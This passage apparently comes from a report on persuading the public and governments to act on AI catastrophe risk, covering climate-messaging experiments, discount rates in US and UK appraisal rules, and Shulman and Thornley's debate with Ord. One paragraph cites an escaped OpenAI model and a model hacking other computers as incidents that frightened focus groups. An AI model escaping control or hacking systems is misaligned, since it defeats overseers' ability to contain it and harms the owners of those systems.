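In the tree-planting task, people searched pages of numbers for certain combinations, and the researchers paid to plant a tree for each page they finished. The letter, the doom message and the exercise about nearness seem to have reduced the number of trees planted. The most likely reason is that these exercises took a long time and the task came last, so people had run out of patience. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, five of the other exercises appeared to increase tree planting, but these three still didn't. The researchers also suggest that dwelling on the damage may have made planting a tree seem futile.

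The letter raised support for climate policies among people at nearly every level of initial belief, whereas most of the exercises did little to raise it among sceptics. The doom message lowered support among people whose initial belief was low to moderate. A campaigner whose audience doubts that AI is dangerous might therefore do better by talking about children than by describing the catastrophe. But the policies included protecting forests and keeping waterways clean, which people can support without believing in climate change.

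The effects were small on average, but those on belief and policy support were much stronger in the United States and other rich Western countries. The researchers also asked academics and members of the public to predict some of the American results. The academics predicted the effects on belief and policy support more accurately than the public did, but neither group could predict the effects on behaviour accurately.

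### Writing to a child and hearing from one

We can't assume that reading a slogan about children would have the same effect as writing the letter, and few campaigns can get a voter to write for three minutes. Someone who has just told a child that they are doing their best for the planet may feel that they ought to support climate policies. The act of writing probably doesn't explain the whole effect, since the exercise about nearness also involved writing and did less well on policy support.

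Later studies of the letter disagree about how well it works. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair et al., 2025) tested 17 exercises and found that the letter improved all the main outcomes, though these were all intentions or beliefs. It made people more likely to say they would act and share information, and it made them expect their actions to achieve more. Exercises that combined several elements, such as having people imagine future outcomes for themselves or those close to them, generally did best.

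Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026) included the letter as a benchmark in *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* because it had done so well before. They gave 31,324 Americans opportunities to take actions such as writing to their representative, signing a petition or donating. This time the letter was nowhere near the top overall. It slightly increased public advocacy, such as joining climate groups and sharing videos, but the effect was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. The letter did best among Democrats. It added seven points on a 100-point scale to their willingness to donate and to move money out of banks that fund fossil fuels, more than any other exercise did.

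The most effective exercise overall barely mentioned victims. It described successful climate campaigns and how taking part would make people happier and connect them with others. It raised public advocacy by ten points and political advocacy by six. In follow-up studies, neither the evidence of success nor the promise of good feelings worked as well alone. An exercise that combined hope of success with fear and injustice was also less effective.

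*AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026) tested letters from the future instead of letters to it. American parents read about two versions of 2050, one in which society had acted on climate change and one in which it hadn't. Some read a factual report, some read letters from a stranger living in 2050, and others read letters that seemed to come from their own child. Parents in the last group had supplied the child's name, age, gender and location, and had picked an avatar, so that an AI model could write the letters.

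Both kinds of letter made parents feel more empathy for people living in 2050, but neither had a detectable effect on support for a package of climate policies. Hearing from their own child affected parents no more than hearing from a stranger. The researchers also gave each parent a 50-cent bonus, which the parent could donate to a reforestation charity. Donations were three to four percentage points higher in the letter groups, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

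This result conflicts less with the 63-country study than it seems to. A gain of 2.6 points on a scale from 0 to 100 equals about 0.16 points on the seven-point scale that Powdthavee and colleagues used. They estimated the effect of the child's letter at −0.05, with an upper bound of 0.14, so they could only just rule out a gain of that size. Their policy package also included higher income tax and less military spending, which is a lot more to ask of people than clean waterways.

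The analysis covered only the 1,654 parents who had read about both futures. These included 659 who were given the factual report and 480 who were given letters from their child, so parents were probably more likely to stop reading the letters. If those who kept reading were more interested, the letters should have looked more persuasive than they were, but they still made no visible difference.

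Powdthavee and colleagues found one possible reason. The good future seemed less likely to parents who read the letters than to parents who read the report. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, so the result is only suggestive. But a moving account of what could go wrong may make a good outcome harder to believe in. An AI campaigner who asked people to imagine their child's last day could have the same problem.

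### The wish to be remembered well

Some appeals to future generations rely on how people want to be remembered rather than on what will happen to anyone. Zaval, Ezra Markowitz and Elke Weber (2015) found that people who cared more about their legacy pledged a larger share of a $10 bonus to an environmental charity, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Focusing on Lasting Legacy Prompts Environmental Action*. That could simply mean generous people care about both.

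The researchers then ran an experiment to test whether thinking about their legacy makes people act differently. Pacific Standard's *He Was a Fine Man—He Recycled* reports that they recruited 312 Americans online and had half of them first write a short essay about how they wanted future generations to remember them. Writing the essay noticeably affected their beliefs about the environment and their behaviour.

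Hurlstone, Price and colleagues later tested the same motive in a game where players could give up money to prevent dangerous climate change. *Activating the legacy motive mitigates intergenerational discounting in the climate game* reports that messages about leaving a good legacy made players less inclined to neglect benefits to later people. Hurlstone and colleagues explain that players cooperated at high levels when they received the benefits themselves in the present, so the difficulty was getting them to make sacrifices for others. Powdthavee and colleagues also cite a 2023 experiment by Syropoulos and others in which writing to one's future child increased donations.

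The wish to leave a good legacy gives people a reason to care about the future that doesn't depend on longtermism. Someone can want their grandchildren to think well of them without believing that a life in the year 3000 matters as much as a life today. But most people don't expect to be remembered for more than a few generations, so the motive probably doesn't extend to the billion years in Bostrom's calculation.

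The effect on donations needs more confirmation, because it was found in a sample of 312 and could easily shrink or disappear in a larger one. In *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) tested ten well-known messages on 13,544 Americans. Six changed several attitudes, by one to four percentage points, but none increased donations. The researchers had also repeated three highly cited experiments and found little sign that their messages worked.

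### The message that won in 23 countries

The most encouraging result for appeals to future generations comes from the Potential Energy Coalition, an American non-profit that runs climate campaigns. According to Hadwen (2023), in *Review of Later is Too Late report*, the coalition surveyed adults online in 23 countries, and designed and analysed the study with partners including Yale's climate communication programme. Participants read one of several arguments for government action on climate change, or none.

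The argument about protecting future generations was the most effective in every country. Climate Advocacy Lab's *Later Is Too Late* reports that it raised strong support for government action by an average of 11 percentage points, compared with seven for an argument about making polluters pay. Health Policy Watch's *Love for future generations motivates people to support climate action* reports that it was also more effective than arguments about the economy, injustice, health and extreme weather.

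The 11-point rise in strong support may be about the same size as the letter's effect in the 63-country study, though it sounds much larger. The Coalition counted only people who chose 5 on a scale from 1 to 5. If one person in nine moved from 4 to 5 and nobody else changed their answer, strong support would rise by 11 points, but the average would rise by only 0.11. That is slightly less than 3% of the distance from 1 to 5, compared with 2.6% for the letter.

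The winning argument also combined an appeal to future generations with an urgent slogan, "later is too late", so the result doesn't show that people respond to distant victims when they feel there is plenty of time.

By 2026 the Coalition was giving different advice. Potential Energy's *A broader audience & greater impact* (2026) recommends replacing moral appeals with appeals to costs that people can feel now. The following month the Coalition released a study, funded by the Rockefeller Foundation, of 83,971 adults in six rich democracies. About 41,100 of them took part in a randomised test of 11 messages. The Rockefeller Foundation (2026) reports that messages about the consequences of climate change were about twice as effective as messages about jobs and innovation. A message about the direct effects of an overheating planet raised support by nine points in the United States and 11 in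 Germany, and a message about health raised it by 15 points in France.

The new test can't show that present harms have overtaken future generations as the best argument, because its 11 messages didn't include the one that won in 2023. The closest message was about preserving nature for future generations, and in Britain it tied for first place with the message about health.

The appeal to future generations did well in another part of the study, where people chose between a message for climate action and an opposing one about families paying higher bills. This test is useful because voters usually hear from both sides. "Protect What You Love for Future Generations" won 62% of the time in Canada, the highest score for any message in any country. Britain was the only country where an argument about energy security did better than the appeal to future generations. An AI campaigner would face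 different opposition, such as claims that slowing down would help China or delay new medicines.

The two studies together suggest that appeals to the future and to the present both work, and that promises of jobs and innovation work less well than either. CleanTechnica's *Fixing Climate Communications* (2026), a commentary on one of them, argues that people say they care about the future but respond to messages about the present. That may be true of some audiences, but it doesn't explain the 2023 experiment, in which people who read about future generations became more supportive than people who read about harms closer to home.

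### Does it help to make the danger feel near?

Many climate campaigns have tried to reduce psychological distance, meaning how far away something feels. A danger can feel distant in time, in space, in whom it will affect (social distance) or in how certain it is (hypothetical distance). The theory is that people will do more about climate change if it feels closer.

Powdthavee and colleagues describe three reviews of this research, which reached mixed conclusions. Keller and others found that researchers define and measure distance so inconsistently that it's hard to draw general lessons. Maiella and others found that people who see climate change as close to them generally do more for the environment, but that some studies show no relationship or the opposite one. Van Valkengoed and others argue that most people already think climate change is real and happening now, and that those who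 find it distant don't necessarily do less about it.

*Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging* defends the theory, partly because making climate change feel near strengthened belief more than anything else tested in the 63-country study. It also counts the letter as support, since writing it reduces social distance by connecting the writer to someone in a later generation. If so, a warning can make a danger feel close without talking about the present, because a child the listener knows may feel closer than a stranger in this year's flood.

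Studies have found conflicting effects on effort. *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation* reports that making climate change feel near consistently increased people's willingness to exert effort against it, although a similar exercise had reduced tree planting in the 63-country study. Describing climate change as a threat to people's way of life also consistently increased willingness, and there was some evidence that the doom message did too. The results may differ because the studies measured effort differently, particularly if the tree-planting results mostly reflect people's impatience to finish a long survey.

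Dire messages have had a bad reputation since 2011, when the psychologists Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer reported that such messages could reduce belief in global warming. Their explanation was that people who believe the world is fair would rather doubt the warning than accept that innocent people will suffer. Later results are more favourable. In the 63-country study, the doom message got far more people to share information, even among sceptics, and it lowered support for policies only among people whose belief in climate change was low to moderate. A frightening post about AI might similarly spread widely while making some doubters less willing to support regulation.

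### How much can a new reason change?

In the 2010s many commentators hoped that people unmoved by climate warnings would support the same policies for other reasons. Bernauer and McGrath (2016), in *Simple reframing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy*, tested this in two experiments with 1,664 Americans. Participants read arguments for climate policy based on reducing climate risks, helping the economy, building better communities or improving health. Which argument they read made almost no difference to their support, even among sceptics.

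None of these arguments was about future generations, so the result doesn't contradict the successes of the letter and the 2023 message. But it suggests that it is hard to change people's views about a familiar issue by giving them another reason. Bernauer and McGrath think people have already heard so many competing claims about climate change that one more paragraph has little effect. They expected framing to work better on people who knew little about the issue or had weak opinions. They also pointed out that switching to a new argument takes money and attention, and recommended that governments continue to justify climate policy mainly as a way to reduce climate risk.

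Messages matched to the audience's politics have had mixed results. Goldwert and colleagues found that an appeal to keep America's natural monuments pure and sacred increased financial advocacy among Republicans by seven points. But a 2026 attempt to repeat an earlier experiment failed, according to FORRT's *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*, an entry in a database of replications. In two studies, presenting environmental appeals in terms of conservative values didn't bring liberals and conservatives closer together. Voelkel and colleagues found that the effects of the best-known climate messages varied little by party.

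### Would the results carry over to AI?

The climate experiments offer almost no evidence about whether appeals to humanity's long-term future persuade people. The child in the letter would be 30 in 2055, and Powdthavee and colleagues' letters were written as if from 2050. Many participants could expect to still be alive then. No participants were asked to care about someone born in the year 3000, or about people who might never be born.

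Climate campaigns are more relevant to the descendants framing, but the two dangers differ in whom they threaten. Climate change gets worse over decades, so a five-year-old will live through far more of the damage than a 70-year-old. Mentioning the five-year-old therefore gives the older listener a new reason to care. An AI catastrophe would probably kill both at once, so mentioning children wouldn't add a danger that the listener had expected to escape. "Your children could die" may still be more persuasive than "you could die", because parents often care more about their children's lives than their own.

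If humanity went extinct, nobody would be alive to read the letter in 2055. An AI campaigner could still adapt the exercise by asking people to write to a child who grew up safely because they and others had acted, though nobody seems to have tried this. The letter would appeal to the same wish for a good legacy, and it would describe success rather than disaster.

The two dangers are also distant in different ways. AI extinction, as people like Hubinger describe it, could happen within ten years and would affect the listener and everyone they know, so it is close in time, in space and socially. It feels remote because of its hypothetical distance, meaning that many people don't believe it will happen. Mentioning children or saying "this decade" doesn't reduce that distance. Powdthavee and colleagues' letters were personal and emotional, but they didn't make parents feel any more certain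 about the effects of climate change.

Climate campaigners can reduce this kind of distance by pointing to damage that has already happened. In the 63-country study, the American version of the exercise about nearness described a record heatwave and two hurricanes. AI campaigners can also point to incidents, such as the escaped OpenAI model that made catastrophe seem more plausible to Engagious' focus groups. But a heatwave is a smaller version of the harm that climate scientists predict. A model that hacks other computers is at most an early step towards extinction, so listeners have to accept more of the argument before the example frightens them.

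AI campaigners may have an advantage because their audience's opinions are less settled. The Rockefeller Foundation reports a 39-point gap between left and right in the United States on climate, while the gap between the shares of liberals and conservatives who worry about AI ending humanity was 17 points in 2026. The questions aren't the same, but the difference is large. If Bernauer and McGrath are right that messages work best on people with weak opinions, an appeal to parents might work better for AI than for climate. That advantage is probably shrinking, because many more people have heard both the warnings and the replies since September 2026.

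The actions open to listeners also differ between climate and AI. Someone worried about the climate can fly less, eat less beef or plant a tree, and the researchers could measure whether they did. Most of what an ordinary person can do about AI is political, so Goldwert and colleagues' results for petitions and letters to representatives are a better guide than those from the tree-planting task. In their experiment, reminding people of a child they knew did less to increase political advocacy than showing them that similar campaigns had won.

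## Can a government's cost-benefit rules count people of the far future?

A civil servant who wants to spend public money on AI safety usually has to show that the benefits would exceed the costs. The official methods for doing this put a very high value on preventing the deaths of people who will be alive when a disaster strikes. They reduce the value of anything that happens a century from now, and they leave out people who would never be born because of the disaster. An official can therefore use the argument about saving present lives almost unchanged in an appraisal, but can't count Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives.

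### Putting a value on fewer deaths

An analyst starts by multiplying the number of people at risk by the cut in each person's chance of dying. If a safety rule cuts that chance by one in 100,000 for a million people, we should expect ten fewer deaths, although nobody will ever know who was saved.

The analyst then converts the deaths into money using the value of a statistical life. This reflects what people will pay for a small cut in their own risk of dying, rather than the price of any particular person's life. Economists estimate it by asking people or by observing their choices, such as how much extra pay they demand for dangerous work. Suppose people will each pay $1,300 to lower their chance of dying this year by one in 10,000. Ten thousand people would together pay $13 million, and we would expect one fewer death among them, so the value of a statistical life is $13 million. The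 US Department of Transportation used $13.2 million for 2023 and uses $14.2 million for 2025.

If the benefits arrive in later years, the analyst discounts them, reducing their value by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. Finally, the analyst compares the total with the policy's cost.

Suppose a programme of AI safety testing would lower every American's chance of dying by 0.1 percentage points. In a population of 340 million, that would prevent 340,000 deaths in expectation. At $13 million per death prevented, the benefit would be worth about $4.4 trillion, without counting any future people. If the whole benefit came ten years later, it would still be worth about $2.2 trillion after discounting at 7% a year.

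This total implies that the average American would pay $13,000 for the programme. Economists infer the value of a statistical life from choices about much smaller risks, so we can't be sure that people would pay that much for a cut ten times as large as the one in 10,000 above. The analyst also has to estimate the cut of 0.1 percentage points, and nobody has statistics on AI catastrophes like the accident counts that road engineers use.

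### What a distant loss is worth today

Governments discount partly because money they don't spend now can earn a return, and partly because people prefer benefits sooner. To find today's value of a future loss, an analyst divides it by (1 + *r*)ᵗ, where *r* is the yearly discount rate and *t* is the number of years until the loss. The rate excludes inflation, which analysts remove separately.

The choice of rate matters enormously over long periods. This is what a loss of $1 trillion in 100 years is worth today:

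| Discount rate | Value today |
|---|---|
| 2% | $138 billion |
| 3% | $52 billion |
| 7% | $1.2 billion |

An agency that uses a 7% discount rate shouldn't spend more than $1.2 billion now to prevent the loss, while one that uses 2% could spend over 100 times as much. If the same loss were 1,000 years away, preventing it would be worth only about $2,500 today, even at 2%.

Discounting would greatly weaken the long-future argument even if analysts counted everybody who might ever live. If each future year is worth as much as this one before discounting, then at a 2% discount rate the next billion years are worth only about 50 times as much as this year, and at 7% about 14 times as much.

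The discount rate matters much less for warnings like Hubinger's, which concern the next ten years. Over a decade, discounting at 2% reduces the value of a benefit by about a fifth, and discounting at 7% halves it. An official who believes that AI could kill people that soon can make the case for preventing it at any of these rates.

### The American rules went back to 2003

US agencies analyse proposed regulations under Circular A-4, guidance from the White House budget office. The 2003 version called for discount rates of 3% and 7%. In November 2023 the Biden administration published a revision that dropped the 7% rate and set a default of 2%, to be updated every three years, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. The revision also set lower rates for the distant future. The American Economic Association reports that these fell gradually to 1.1% for effects between 2164 and 2172.

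Agencies had used the new version for less than a year when President Trump ordered the budget office to revoke it. According to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*, it applied to newly proposed rules from March 2024, and the office rescinded it in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 text. EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* argues that the 2% rate had wide support among experts and was much more favourable to policies that protect future generations. Susan Dudley, who once led the White House office that reviews regulations, called the reversal "the right thing to do" in E&E News' *Trump's 10-for-1 regs order jettisons rulemaking revamp*.

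A separate document, Circular A-94, covers federal spending programmes, so it would apply to most government funding for AI safety research. The budget office's director, Russell Vought, revoked the 2023 version of this circular too and restored the 1992 version in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025).

When the discount rates for regulations went back from 2% to 3% and 7%, the official value of preventing a trillion-dollar loss in 100 years fell by at least 60%, though nobody had learned anything new about the next century. Campaigners who rely on a low discount rate therefore depend on a number that the next administration can change.

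### Britain has moved the other way

British officials follow the Green Book, the Treasury's manual for judging public spending and policy. HM Treasury's *Discounting Green Book supplementary guidance* (2026), published in February, built the discount rate from this formula:

*r* = δ + μ*g* + *L*

The first term, δ, is impatience, the preference for having a benefit now rather than later, and the Treasury set it at 0.5%. The second, μ*g*, is included because people are expected to be richer in future and so to gain less from an extra pound. The Treasury assumed that consumption per person would grow by 2% a year (*g*) and set μ, which measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, at 1. The last term, *L*, is a 1% allowance for catastrophes and other risks that appraisals usually leave out. The three terms add up to 3.5%.

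Only δ reduces a benefit's value simply because it comes later. An extra year of life is worth as much to a rich person as to a poor one, so the Treasury left out μ*g* when a policy affected life or health, which lowered the rate to 1.5%. It also lowered the rates after 30 years and again after 75, because the right values are uncertain that far ahead. Under this schedule, saving a life in 100 years counts for about 28% as much as saving one today.

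That is much less than people say they want. Law and colleagues' American participants valued a person living in 100 years at about 86% of a person alive now, though they favoured the present more when the researchers reversed the question. This rough comparison suggests that official rules could give the next few generations more weight without going beyond what the public says it believes.

Since 2018, officials following the Green Book have also ended their present-value calculations at 125 years, as HM Treasury noted when it commissioned a new review of the discount rate. Under the February guidance, they were to repeat the calculation without δ for proposals with effects beyond 50 years and explain the difference.

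The allowance for catastrophe, *L*, causes a problem when appraising policies meant to prevent catastrophe. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, found that *L* was supposed to cover existential risk, individual mortality and the risk of projects becoming obsolete, "each in unspecified quantities". If the whole 1% a year were extinction risk, humanity would have a 63% chance of dying out within a century. If a policy makes catastrophe less likely, future benefits become more certain, so the rate used to judge the policy should fall, but a fixed *L* doesn't reflect this change.

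Freeman and Groom recommended keeping the 1% but justifying it differently. Most public projects pay off best when the economy is doing well, which makes them less valuable than projects that pay off when people badly need help, such as protection against disasters. The two economists therefore proposed a lower rate for measures against severe risks to the whole of society, such as pandemic preparedness and counter-terrorism. They didn't mention AI, but measures to prevent a loss of control over it seem to fit their definition.

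The effect over a century would be large:

| British rates | Value today of £1 trillion in 100 years |
|---|---|
| February 2026 guidance | £51 billion |
| Freeman and Groom's standard rates | £78 billion |
| Freeman and Groom's rates for protection against disasters | £339 billion |

In September the Treasury announced that it would cut the headline rate from 3.5% to 3%, saying this would give transport, housing and social infrastructure projects a "fairer hearing" (Reuters, *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment*, 2026). The chancellor confirmed the cut in the Budget, and ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and another five in part, according to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works. To get the lower rate the review proposed for disaster protection, a department would have to persuade the Treasury to make an exception,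 and advocates of AI safety could help it make that case.

### People who would never be born

Both the American and British methods can count people who aren't alive yet but will exist in any case, but neither counts people who would otherwise never exist. A child born in 2030 who would die in a catastrophe in 2035 belongs in the total. So do people in 2110 who would use a flood barrier built today, although benefits count for less the later they come.

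The value of a statistical life can't cover the births that extinction would prevent, because it measures what people would pay to reduce their own risk of dying, and someone who is never born faces no such risk and can't pay. The British formula also leaves these births out, since it uses consumption per person and has no term for population size. An analyst assessing the possibility that AI kills everyone in 2035 would count the deaths, often only those in the analyst's own country, and enter nothing for the generations that would have followed.

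For effects more than 125 years away, Freeman and Groom recommended analyzing welfare directly instead of using a standard discount rate. Analysts would have to decide whose welfare to include, so in principle they could count additional people as a benefit. But that would mean persuading a finance ministry to accept the moral premise that Nanda and Alexander wanted to avoid.

### Why future people may not be needed

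Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes* that leaving out future generations matters less than it seems to. They say governments can't base policy on the long-future argument, but that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending far more than governments now do.

Shulman and Thornley object that the long-future argument demands too much. If it would be an overwhelming moral loss for future generations never to exist, then almost any sacrifice is worth making for a tiny reduction in existential risk. A government that accepted this might pay scientists large salaries to stay away from slightly risky technologies, or build underground colonies whose residents could never leave. To fund this, it would have to raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks. Very cautious regulation might also deny people cures for their diseases.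 Shulman and Thornley call such a policy "democratically unacceptable", meaning that a democratic government couldn't adopt and sustain it.

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis doesn't have this problem, because it starts from what citizens would pay for their own safety. Shulman and Thornley considered a package of American measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. They estimated that it would reduce the chance of a global catastrophe, which they defined as an event that kills at least five billion people, over the next decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

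| Step | Shulman and Thornley's figure |
|---|---|
| Reduction in the chance of a global catastrophe | 0.1 percentage points |
| An American's chance of dying if one happens | At least 5 in 9 |
| American deaths averted, in a population of 330 million | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million per death | $1.27 trillion |
| Value after discounting at 7% for ten years | $646 billion |
| Part of that value going to Americans alive today | $517 billion |
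| Cost of the package | Less than $400 billion |

They chose these inputs to be cautious. The $7 million was the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range at the time, and the calculation assumes that the government pays everything at the start and gets the benefit only at the end. Their best guess was that the package would reduce the danger by 0.5 percentage points, which makes the benefits over five times the costs. If the calculation also uses the department's main figure of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate, the ratio rises to over 20.

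The size of the reduction is the hardest figure to check. Shulman and Thornley didn't have room to defend it in full. To illustrate it, they asked readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours, and said it seemed plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. They took most of their risk estimates from the philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote *The Precipice*, a book about existential risk. For the next century, Ord estimated a 10% existential risk from AI, a 3% existential risk from engineered pandemics, and a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war. Together these imply a risk of about 17% per century, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is spread evenly. A reduction of 0.1 percentage points would remove about a twentieth of the decade's risk, which sounds achievable, but a reduction of 0.5 points would remove more than a quarter, which is a lot to expect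 from one country's programme.

The cautious version also passes by only a modest margin. When Shulman and Thornley valued each healthy year of life saved at $100,000, rather than each death prevented, the benefit came to $412 billion, against a cost of $400 billion. Some American health analysts use $50,000, which would halve the benefit and make the whole package fail, though Shulman and Thornley think many of its parts would still pass.

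In their detailed estimate, Shulman and Thornley put the total cost at $320 billion, of which at most $10 billion is for AI safety research and governance. Most of the rest is for pandemics, where they have better evidence. They cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If a pandemic that bad happens about once a century, as in the past, the pandemic measures pay for themselves without anyone having to forecast an unprecedented disaster.

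That argument can't be made for an AI programme, but the programme is cheap enough that a small effect would justify it. On the cautious assumptions, $10 billion would be worth spending for the sake of Americans alive today if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by one in 50,000. An official who thinks the danger is real could easily believe the programme would do that. One who thinks the research would achieve nothing, or would speed up dangerous work, will reject it however small the required reduction is.

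### Would longtermists lose much?

Shulman and Thornley think a government following ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one devoted to the far future. Both governments would begin with the same measures, such as AI safety research and early detection of new diseases, because these save lives soon and also protect later generations, and further spending would achieve less and less.

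They illustrate this with made-up numbers for engineered diseases. Suppose an outbreak infecting more than 1,000 people has a 10% chance of happening this decade, and such an outbreak has a 10% chance of becoming an existential catastrophe. The overall risk of catastrophe is then 1%. Safer research would halve the first probability, and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone removes half a percentage point of risk, but adding the second after the first removes only a quarter of a point. Governments would adopt measures too expensive to pass a cost-benefit test after all the cheaper ones, when even less risk was left to remove.

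This reasoning is persuasive for measures that work on the same danger, but it is weaker if the cheap measures turn out not to work on AI at all. Slowing AI down for decades might then be the only measure that helps, and ordinary analysis would count as a cost the medicines that people alive today would miss.

The two policies differ most over what Shulman and Thornley call pure longtermist goods, which do little for people alive now. The main example they give is a refuge where a small group could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild civilisation. A refuge fails an ordinary cost-benefit test because it would save hardly any of today's population.

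Shulman and Thornley would include such projects by counting what they call altruistic willingness to pay, the amount citizens would give to uphold their moral commitments. The idea comes from the legal scholars Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein and has precedents. When the US Department of Justice assessed a rule on access to buildings, it considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to help people who do. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year to protect humanity's long-term future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on it. Shulman and Thornley think that would be enough for extensive refuges.

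People of the far future would then affect the calculation only as far as people alive today care about them. A persuasive campaign that raised the average amount people would pay from $5 to $10 would therefore double the budget. But the figure would probably come from a survey, and people might say they would pay $5 for almost any good cause if asked about it alone. When Coleman and colleagues had people rank extinction against healthcare and education, it came near the bottom.

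Shulman and Thornley also want longtermists to accept this as a limit. They think longtermists should try to increase citizens' concern for the future, but shouldn't lobby governments, even privately, to spend more than that concern justifies. One reason is respect for their fellow citizens' preferences. Another is that people may refuse to work with longtermists if they suspect that longtermists want to impose heavy burdens on the present generation.

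### Ord's objections

Ord agreed that concern for people alive today could justify substantial spending, but doubted that it would justify enough. In a public exchange about an earlier draft, he pointed out that Britain has about a fifth as many people as the United States, and guessed that its agencies value a statistical life at about a fifth as much. A package that only just passes a cost-benefit test in the United States would therefore fail in Britain by a factor of about 25. Even in the United States, some parts of the package would probably fail if officials assessed them separately. Officials also dislike basing large decisions on speculative estimates.

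Thornley replied that the draft had used very cautious assumptions, and added a paragraph with more favourable ones. He also said that a speculative but unbiased estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. These replies are more convincing for the United States than for Britain. Dividing the most favourable American ratio, just over 20, by Ord's 25 gives about 0.8, so Britain still couldn't justify paying for the whole package alone.

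Thornley thought smaller countries could share the cost. Ord answered that such agreements are notoriously hard to reach, and that relying on them makes it harder to claim that governments need only ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Thornley gave the example of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. In Sunstein's account, it succeeded partly because the United States would have gained from acting alone and even more if others joined.

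Ord also denied that the long-future argument must demand too much, because someone can care equally about people in every century and still think there are limits to what a government may force its citizens to give up. He himself had suggested that the world eventually spend only about 1% of its income on protecting its future. He thought Shulman and Thornley were attacking a position that no serious advocate held.

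Thornley said they had in mind the best-known version of the argument, which multiplies an enormous expected population by the value of each life. Policymakers who had heard only that version might assume that longtermists wanted to put it into practice. He accepted that more moderate versions exist, but said a government can't use them to decide where to stop spending. An official still needs to know how much a measure must reduce the danger for each billion dollars it costs, and Ord's 1% sets only a total budget.

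They also disagreed about the phrase "democratically unacceptable". Ord saw nothing undemocratic in asking leaders to act for future people, since voters often admire leaders who see a moral problem before the public does, as with the ending of slavery. Thornley agreed about advocacy, but thought it would be wrong, as well as impractical, for a government to go far beyond what its citizens were willing to pay. Ord said that governments routinely adopt wasteful policies, such as one that costs $10 million and saves a tenth of a life in expectation, and nobody calls them undemocratic. Thornley conceded this and said he meant policies whose total cost was also very large.

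Ord's remaining objection was that cost-benefit arguments have some influence on civil servants making fairly routine decisions, but little on voters or elected politicians, who have to think about re-election. He said many people who would benefit from such analysis find it boring, and some are repelled by it. He thought concern for future generations could motivate both the public and policymakers in a way that a calculation couldn't.

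Thornley replied that he and Shulman were proposing a test for deciding which measures governments should fund. Advocates could use other arguments to win support for measures that passed the test, he said, and had reason to talk about future generations if that helped. Ord had already said he would be more sympathetic to this version of the proposal, and he concluded that they didn't disagree much.

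Ord cited no data, but some of the experiments support him. Coleman and colleagues taught people to multiply a disaster's probability by its size, but this didn't change those people's priorities. The evidence that appeals to future generations would move people more is mixed. Messages about protecting future generations have done well in climate campaigns, while longtermism came last in Rethink Priorities' British pilot. A campaigner could reasonably cite the $517 billion in a submission to a budget office and talk to voters about their children.

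## What do politicians respond to, and how far ahead do they look?

Ord thought concern for future generations could move politicians in a way that cost-benefit analysis couldn't. Politicians who talk about AI sometimes mention future generations, but usually as people who will enjoy its benefits rather than as people who might never be born. Politicians who have backed warnings of extinction seem to have responded mainly to the experts and company heads who issued them.

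### Voters can't see a disaster that didn't happen

Most democratic politicians face an election within five years. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe over the next ten years is 10%, close to Hubinger's estimate, and a new law would halve it. If the risk is the same every year, the law cuts the chance of a catastrophe during a four-year term from about 4% to 2%. With or without the law, there will very probably be no catastrophe before the next election, so voters can't tell whether the law helped, though they may well notice its drawbacks.

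Extinction weakens the electoral incentive further. Flood survivors may vote out a government that neglected flood defences, but nobody would be left to vote out a government that let AI kill everyone. Politicians surely still have a personal reason to act, because they and their families would die too.

The best-known evidence that voters neglect prevention comes from *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009), which compared US disaster spending with election results. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster, and doubling relief payments before an election raised the party's share of the vote by about half a percentage point on average. Voters did not reward spending on preparedness, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on it prevented about $15 of later damage.

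Voters have had few chances to reward large-scale prevention, though. According to Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021), preparedness received only 3% of federal disaster spending between 1985 and 2010, and any reward for such small sums would be hard to detect. The article also describes a later study, which found that people opposed preparedness spending because they lacked information about its advantages over relief, not because they had never lived through a disaster. If the same is true of AI, a frightening incident may not win support for prevention unless somebody also explains what prevention would achieve.

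People also resist long-term spending because they distrust government. From survey experiments with Americans, the political scientists Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews concluded in *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* (2012) that people valued later benefits less largely because they doubted the benefits would arrive, rather than because they were impatient. In later experiments, people were more willing to pay now for future benefits when they trusted the institution in charge of the money. A campaigner for AI testing might therefore win more support by naming a trusted body to run the tests than by describing the people the tests would save.

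These findings are a problem for both framings. Politicians have more reason to listen to warnings about people alive today because, unlike people in the far future, they can vote. But voters can't see the deaths that a safety law prevents in 2030, just as they can't see the births it makes possible in 2300.

### Telling lawmakers about extinction

ControlAI, a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, has spent two years telling lawmakers that AI could cause human extinction. García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes the group's meetings with members of the UK Parliament and the devolved legislatures between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Around 80–85% of these lawmakers were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. After a briefing, one in three agreed to support ControlAI's campaign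 statement in public.

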